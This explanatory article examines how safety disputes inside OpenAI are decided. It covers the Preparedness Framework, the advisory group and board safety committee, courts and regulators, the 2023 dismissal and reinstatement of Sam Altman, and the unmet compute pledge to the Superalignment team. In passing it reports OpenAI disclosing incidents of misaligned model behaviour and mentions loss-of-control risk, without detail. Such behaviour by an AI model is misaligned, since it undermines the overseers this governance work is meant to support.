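# Who settles safety disputes inside AI companies

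## Who can decide a safety dispute at an AI company

Zico Kolter chairs the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. He testified at a trial in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, noted that the public still did not know when or why the committee had made these requests.

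An internal safety dispute is a disagreement inside an AI developer over whether a model, test, release or policy is safe enough, in which at least one side has a duty or a stated concern about safety. Kolter testified that he met no pushback, so his two cases were among the mild ones. Other disputes have split companies. They can be about anything from how a chatbot talks to teenagers to whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. One side is usually made up of people who test models or research their risks, and the other of product and research heads who want to ship. The leadership, meaning the founders and executives who run the company from day to day, ranks above both sides, and a board of directors ranks above the leadership.

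Courts, regulators and attorneys general (the chief law officers of US states, who can investigate and sue companies and who supervise charities) can intervene in a dispute from outside the company in four ways. They can decide the disputed question themselves, for instance by ordering a model off the market. They can limit who may take the decision, or on what grounds. They can penalise a decision afterwards, and they can make the record public, showing who argued what. Only the first of these replaces the company's judgement with the outside body's own. A fine comes after the release, and a published record may embarrass a chief executive without taking the model off the market.

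### A contested release at OpenAI, on paper

Several large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (the second, dated 15 April 2025) is unusually clear about who makes the final decision.

OpenAI's procedure applies only to a new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability in one of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. The potential harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. Much of what staff argue about falls outside this scope. For example, other policies cover a chatbot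 that flatters a user in a mental-health crisis, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in the 2025 revision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff who review risk findings and advise the leadership, makes the final decision when the framework's scope is unclear. Scope is one of the few questions it settles on its own, and a ruling on it can prevent a dispute from arising. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the day before the new framework appeared. Its stated reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 report in the newsletter Obsolete.

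Every covered model next goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would make a capable model look incapable. They send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The scores don't automatically determine the finding. OpenAI describes it as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, so two competent people could read the same results differently.

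It should be clearer who does the testing. The framework identifies the testers only as "our team". For some time this was the Preparedness team, but OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, with all governance under the SAG. By August 2026, it was disputed whether the Preparedness team still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, and OpenAI replied that it remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The time allowed for tests is also disputed. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut it from months to days, which the company's spokesperson said was not a "very fair" description.

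A model that reaches the level OpenAI calls High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. The responsible staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI says the SAG will try to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

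All of this produces a recommendation, but the leadership makes the decision. The framework defines the leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them" and gives that person the task of "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Those decisions include whether to release a model.

The SAG advises the leadership on these decisions, but the leadership need not wait for its advice. In OpenAI's words, "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair has the final say within the group. If the SAG and the chief executive disagree about a release, the chief executive's decision stands, and within a year he can choose a different SAG. This is normal for an advisory body, but it means the SAG's influence depends on persuasion and on the written record of its work. OpenAI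 promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and an employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An employee who thinks the company has broken the framework can use the company's policy on raising concerns.

That leaves OpenAI's board. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees the processes, can review decisions and can demand reports from the leadership, but the full board holds the power to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" "where necessary". Other documents give the committee more power. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the SSC, along with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms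 under which the SSC can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release. Under the same terms, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI never wrote these terms into the framework. The group also writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, a hedge it uses because OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle how far the right extends.

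A board can use its power to overturn a decision only if it hears about the dispute. Under the 2024 announcement, the leadership briefs the SSC on major releases, so the committee learns of a contested decision largely from the people who made it, though OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. However, Kolter testified that, besides the two formal requests, the committee had often asked for more data before a final review, and a delay had followed.

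OpenAI's chief executive still has the final say on release decisions, after several announcements about the company's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it said that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had committed in 2025 to updating the framework before any model reached Critical, but the rewrite was still unfinished when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level on 1 September 2026. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This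 would bring the argument about safety forward from release to training, which the 2025 text covers thinly, but it would not in itself settle who rules on a disputed safety case.

### What a court needs before it can act

A judge can consider whether a model is safe enough only if someone sues, not simply because an engineer asks. The person suing needs standing, a legal claim and, for most claims, a harm that has already happened, and must file within the time limit.

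Standing is the right to bring a case. In US federal courts, plaintiffs must show that they have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Fear of a future injury seldom qualifies. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who expected the government to intercept their calls lacked standing, because the harm was not "certainly impending". *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to the problem of AI risk. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other suspects. The Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for the false mark, but the other 6,332 could not, because the danger to them had never materialised. If a safety team believes that a release carries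 a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, everyone is in the same position as those 6,332 people until something goes wrong. State courts set their own rules on standing, some of them looser, but they also require a recognised legal claim.

A court can decide a safety dispute only if someone brings a recognized legal claim, and an allegation that the company misjudged the risk is not one. Negligence and product liability claims require an injury. A contract claim requires a promise made to the plaintiff, and a safety framework is the company's own policy, which by itself ordinarily gives neither staff nor the public a contractual right. Fraud requires a false statement that somebody relied on. If a charity has strayed from its purpose, normally only the attorney general can sue.

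Shareholders can sue directors over a safety decision, but judges defer to directors who decide in good faith and on proper information, even when the decision turns out badly. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's for-profit company and many others, makes an exception where a board made no real effort to oversee a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had spread listeria and killed three people, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A company with an advisory group, a board committee and minutes of their meetings can cite them in its defence against that charge, whatever it decided. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders'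 interests. In Delaware, stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, but they must generally together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

Timing is a problem for a dissenter who goes to court. Limitation periods bar old claims; California, for example, allows two years for most personal injuries. To stop a release, a plaintiff needs an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before the launch. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court required a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. There is usually no injury to plead before the release, and if one occurs afterwards, the judge is by then ruling on compensation.

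An employee fired for objecting has been personally harmed, and California's SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. The judge in such a case rules on the dismissal and may never consider the model.

Lawsuits do expose what happens inside companies. During discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so a plaintiff can obtain papers that no outsider would otherwise see. Witnesses then testify in public. Kolter was testifying in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which was about the company's nonprofit commitments, not the two models that his committee wanted to hold back.

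### What regulators can do

Regulators don't need an injured plaintiff in order to act. The table lists three laws that already let them act against developers of frontier models, or soon will.

| Law | Main duties of the developer | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models; powers of enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
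| California, SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

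The Commission is the only one of these enforcers that can address the disputed safety question itself. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The two American statutes rely on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can penalise the company for departing from it. The attorney general has no general power to rule that a model should stay off the market if it passed the company's own procedure.

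It therefore matters which document the company offers to the state. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, instead of offering the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version. It lacks the instruction to halt development at Critical, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, where the older document commits the company to work with outside testers under certain conditions. The criticism is fair on those points but omits that the newer document covers more risks. It counts as systemic any risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a far lower bar than the older framework's thousands of deaths. It also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the older framework's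 three tracked areas. OpenAI says the older framework stays in use and goes beyond what the law demands. To explain who decides, the company refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the last word.

Other states have gone beyond disclosure, or tried to. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits starting in 2028. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, called for the attorney general to license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would help a developer defend itself in court against claims of harm.

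Congress had not finished a federal law by the end of 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would widen incident reporting and add audits where AI systems help to build their successors. They also described a proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

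### The pressures on whoever decides

Under its written procedure, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The SAG also considers other companies' models when it judges how much risk a release adds. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for shared safety thresholds so that cautious developers would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

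Money can influence the overseers as well as the executives. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release, owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, so a halt that lowers the share price also shrinks the nonprofit's endowment. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The same group asks whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It is fair to ask this about any government customer, because an agency that buys a model has its own view of what the model should refuse to do.

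Control over computing power is a less visible way to influence a safety dispute. Safety research and testing use the same scarce processors as products, and under the framework the leadership decides what resources the safeguards get. A team can therefore win agreement for a safety measure but lack the computing power to carry it out.

Staff have leverage because they can leave, often for a competitor. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its work on alignment (making models behave as people intend), left for Anthropic in August 2024. But when a safety researcher resigns, the company has one fewer person arguing for caution. Publicity may be more effective than resignations. OpenAI published the second version of its framework shortly after Obsolete asked about Candela's departure, though nothing shows that the inquiry prompted the publication.

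### What staff report, and what never comes out

*It's about power*, a 2023 study by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about how such disputes go in technology firms. The participants came from five continents and many worked outside the largest companies. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not get a concern resolved, which the researchers attributed to insecure personal circumstances and to what the organisations rewarded. They concluded that training people to spot ethical problems does little if they have no power to act.

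*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Ali, Christin and colleagues, draws on interviews with workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The companies prioritised launches over ethics. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics the companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on, so individuals bore the personal risk of raising an issue. The point about reorganisations fits the history of OpenAI's Preparedness team rather well.

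Both studies offer evidence of how a concern stalls, but neither measures how often safety staff lose disputes. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey on ethics, and most of the participants were not making decisions about catastrophic risk at a frontier laboratory. Both studies also predate OpenAI's current formal procedures.

A larger gap in the public record is the disputes that ended quietly. If a tester objects, the SAG agrees, and the leadership adds a safeguard and ships the model three weeks late, nobody has a reason to tell a newspaper. If the tester loses and nothing bad happens, the dispute usually goes unreported too. The known cases are mostly those that ended in a resignation, a dismissal, a leak, an injury or a lawsuit, so counting who won them cannot show how often leadership overrules its safety staff. Including the missing cases might or might not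 make the companies look better.

Even insiders can struggle to learn the facts. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "very siloed" that they did not know what the company had promised or who was working on it. The framework OpenAI published that week did not name the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

Companies have begun to disclose more about safety incidents, under rules they set themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI published rules for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six previously unreported incidents, one from October 2025. Researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access to a developer's systems and premises as an employee,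 may provide an outside check on that judgement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators, and the assessment protocol includes provisions for resolving disputes between them and the company.

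## OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back, 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI had neither a Preparedness Framework nor a board safety committee. The directors of a nonprofit had ultimate authority over the company, and they dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17. By the following Wednesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

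Most of the detailed evidence emerged in 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed*, the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had misled anyone. Musk owns a competing AI company, and two of the main witnesses, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and former chief technology officer Mira Murati, have founded competitors too. Sutskever also holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he stood to lose money if his testimony damaged the company.

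### The powers of the nonprofit's directors

OpenAI sold its products through a for-profit subsidiary controlled by a nonprofit. Microsoft was by far the subsidiary's largest investor but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had warned all investors that the subsidiary had no obligation to make a profit. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI, held no shares in it.

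Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 by then, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but OpenAI's own review after the dismissal also found that the board had acted within its powers.

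The directors still needed a majority. Three had left earlier in 2023, leaving six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, before the trial. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

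### Six days in November

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive.

The board announced its decision on Friday. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities, but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

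Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman about a possible return while they looked for another chief executive. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

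On Sunday the board said in a statement that it stood by its decision, and it chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati after two days. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between early that evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him that things looked "very bad", because the directors had explained their reasons to her and would not change their minds.

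On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. More than 750 of them signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had helped organise the dismissal announced three days earlier, also signed.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. The third member was Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman testified that he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return and had wanted a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

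Taylor and Summers then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board at the same time. A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so, so the finding does not fully clear Altman. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the inquiry produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check the finding against the evidence. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the quality of the inquiry.

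### How far safety was the reason

OpenAI's summary of the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Shear, whom the old board had picked, wrote publicly in November 2023 that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The board's statements that week described a failure of transparency and did not mention an unsafe model.

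The directors' later accounts are compatible with that, but they describe a larger problem. In a 2024 podcast, Toner accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She testified in 2026 that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one action (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. She said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was really supervising the business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

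The board was sometimes poorly informed, as with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner, who has no such ties, gave a similar account.

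The one argument that was openly about OpenAI's safety record concerned a paper Toner published in October 2023, which included implied criticism of the company's approach to safety. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley herself wanted Toner removed from the board. Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, did not side with Toner in this argument. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and at one point he supported removing her.

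Sutskever set out that case in a 52-page memo, which he sent only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Much of the rest is about management, such as a complaint that Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. At the trial, Sutskever connected this behaviour to safety, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

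Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". In a 2022 document she had complained to Altman of constant panic and changing priorities. Yet in 2023 she reportedly told staff that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, and Sutskever reportedly said that Altman should not have his finger on the button. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites the journalist Karen Hao for both remarks. Murati also texted Altman on the Sunday night that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". If she described their position accurately, they were worried about who would control a far more powerful future system, which is a safety concern even if no current model was at issue.

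Altman denies the central charge. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He disagreed with all four former colleagues who had testified that he was dishonest, and he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

OpenAI's lawyers have also suggested that some directors had a different loyalty. On the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more open to this than he was, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this and said she had not brought about the call with Anthropic. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. They show that the directors were willing to consider a competitor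 with a reputation for caution, but they are weak evidence of the motive for the dismissal because they came after it.

The directors had concluded that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. This was not an ordinary internal safety dispute, because they were not ruling on whether a model was safe enough to release. But it has direct consequences for safety, because a board that receives false information about safety approvals cannot tell when it should intervene.

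### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

One sworn account concerns such an approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, that reviewed models before release.

Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She then made sure the review took place as a precaution (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

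Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, and his deposition identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before it announced Altman's dismissal. The memo doesn't corroborate Murati's testimony, because Sutskever got the story and the screenshots from her and never asked Kwon about it. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he could not say whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed that. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

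Musk's lawyer went further than either witness, asserting to Schizer that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer depended on the lawyer's account, and Murati's testimony contradicts an important part of that account, since she says she made sure the review took place. She still claims that Altman misrepresented legal advice in a way that would have let a model skip a safety check. That claim is serious, but it rests on her word and Kwon's reported answer, and Altman denies in general terms that he deceived people.

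The press has reported two earlier episodes. In March 2025 Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval, and that the independent directors learned of this from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Coverage of the trial also lists the Indian release among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. The complaint against Altman in that case is that he did not tell his board Microsoft had skipped the approval.

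### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or regulator overturned their decision. They took him back because at least some of them came to believe that OpenAI would not survive if they refused.

Executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. Toner's position was defensible because the directors owed a duty to humanity and not to investors, but OpenAI's structure gave them no guidance on whether humanity would be better off without the company.

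The staff faced much more direct financial pressure than the board. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many employees stood to lose a great deal. The independent directors held no shares, and Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about his.

It's impossible to know how many people signed the letter for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because their colleagues had. Hundreds of employees had posted hearts online in support of his return, but some signed for reasons that had little to do with him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to prioritize safety. The number of signatures therefore shows how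 many people wanted OpenAI to stay together, but it is poor evidence of how many believed Altman over the board. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to leave credible, because 750 people could continue together under Altman at the company that already provided OpenAI's computing power. Otherwise they would have had to find other jobs, or new investors and an enormous supply of computing power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and said that he was trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer called Microsoft "instrumental" in the reinstatement, and the text messages fit that description better. They show that Microsoft, an investor with no vote, took part in the negotiations over who would sit on the board. Altman wrote that he and Nadella had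 told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement for the board did not work, and Murati wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Nadella also testified that he had feared a mass departure, which would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar (2026).

The directors made all of this worse by refusing to explain the dismissal. Nadella testified that he never received "a specific answer" about why Altman was dismissed, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed the board for a fuller justification. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not specify what he had done wrong. The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources, since most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati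 and neither of them had defended the decision to the staff. They were also under legal pressure. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused the company of an "intimidation tactic"; she said a company lawyer had claimed that the directors would breach their duties if they did not resign and OpenAI fell apart.

### Whether better preparation could have held

Sutskever's testimony supports the view that the board lost because it prepared poorly. He said the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. In his memo he had suggested several people for them to talk to, including two senior colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He had not spoken to Kwon or to other people the memo named. If the board had interviewed them, it might have had examples it could publish without exposing Murati.

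The directors had also failed to secure the support of Murati, their choice to replace Altman. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would legitimise it, and complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If that was her position before the vote, the directors should have known it before they announced her appointment.

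Preparation would also have been risky. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Every further interview, and any warning to Microsoft, would have made a leak more likely. Waiting for the share sale to close would have removed one of the staff's reasons to revolt, but given Altman more time to change the balance on the board.

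Even so, a better-prepared board could probably have held out longer, perhaps for good. The threat to leave worked because almost everyone joined it, including Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who had built the case against Altman. If the two of them had defended the decision to the staff on the Friday, with examples, fewer people would have signed, and Microsoft would have had a reason to keep working with the company that remained. But Altman would still have been free to start again elsewhere, and Microsoft could have offered him the money and computing power to do it.

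## OpenAI's compute pledge to its safety team and its exit agreements, 2024

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, began leading a new team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever also sat on the company's board until he lost his seat that November. OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power, but executives kept turning down its requests for chips. The leadership never said that the research was unnecessary or that it was withdrawing the promise. By late May 2024, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

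### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Compute is processing power, in practice large numbers of specialised chips. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to run that research on a vast scale, which would require a great deal of compute. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

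The pledge did not fully specify the amount. The 20% applied to compute "secured to date", so purchases after July 2023 would not count. It was due "over the next four years", by July 2027, but the pledge set no schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year.

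The table shows how much these readings differ, assuming OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, a number invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Total in chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% a year, then the remainder | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

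Under the most generous reading of the pledge, OpenAI would have to provide four times as much compute as under either of the others, but this would be a shrinking share of its total as it bought more chips. If OpenAI had a million chips by 2027, 20,000 would be 2% of them.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. The announcement first introduces the team and dedicates the compute to "this effort", which most readers took to mean the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the compute to the problem, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. On a natural reading, then, the 20% was for research on future, much more capable systems, whichever team did it.

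### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its allocation came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the sources said that senior staff routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

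William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, made a similar claim under his own name. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee, he said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2% of compute, and on the oldest hardware.

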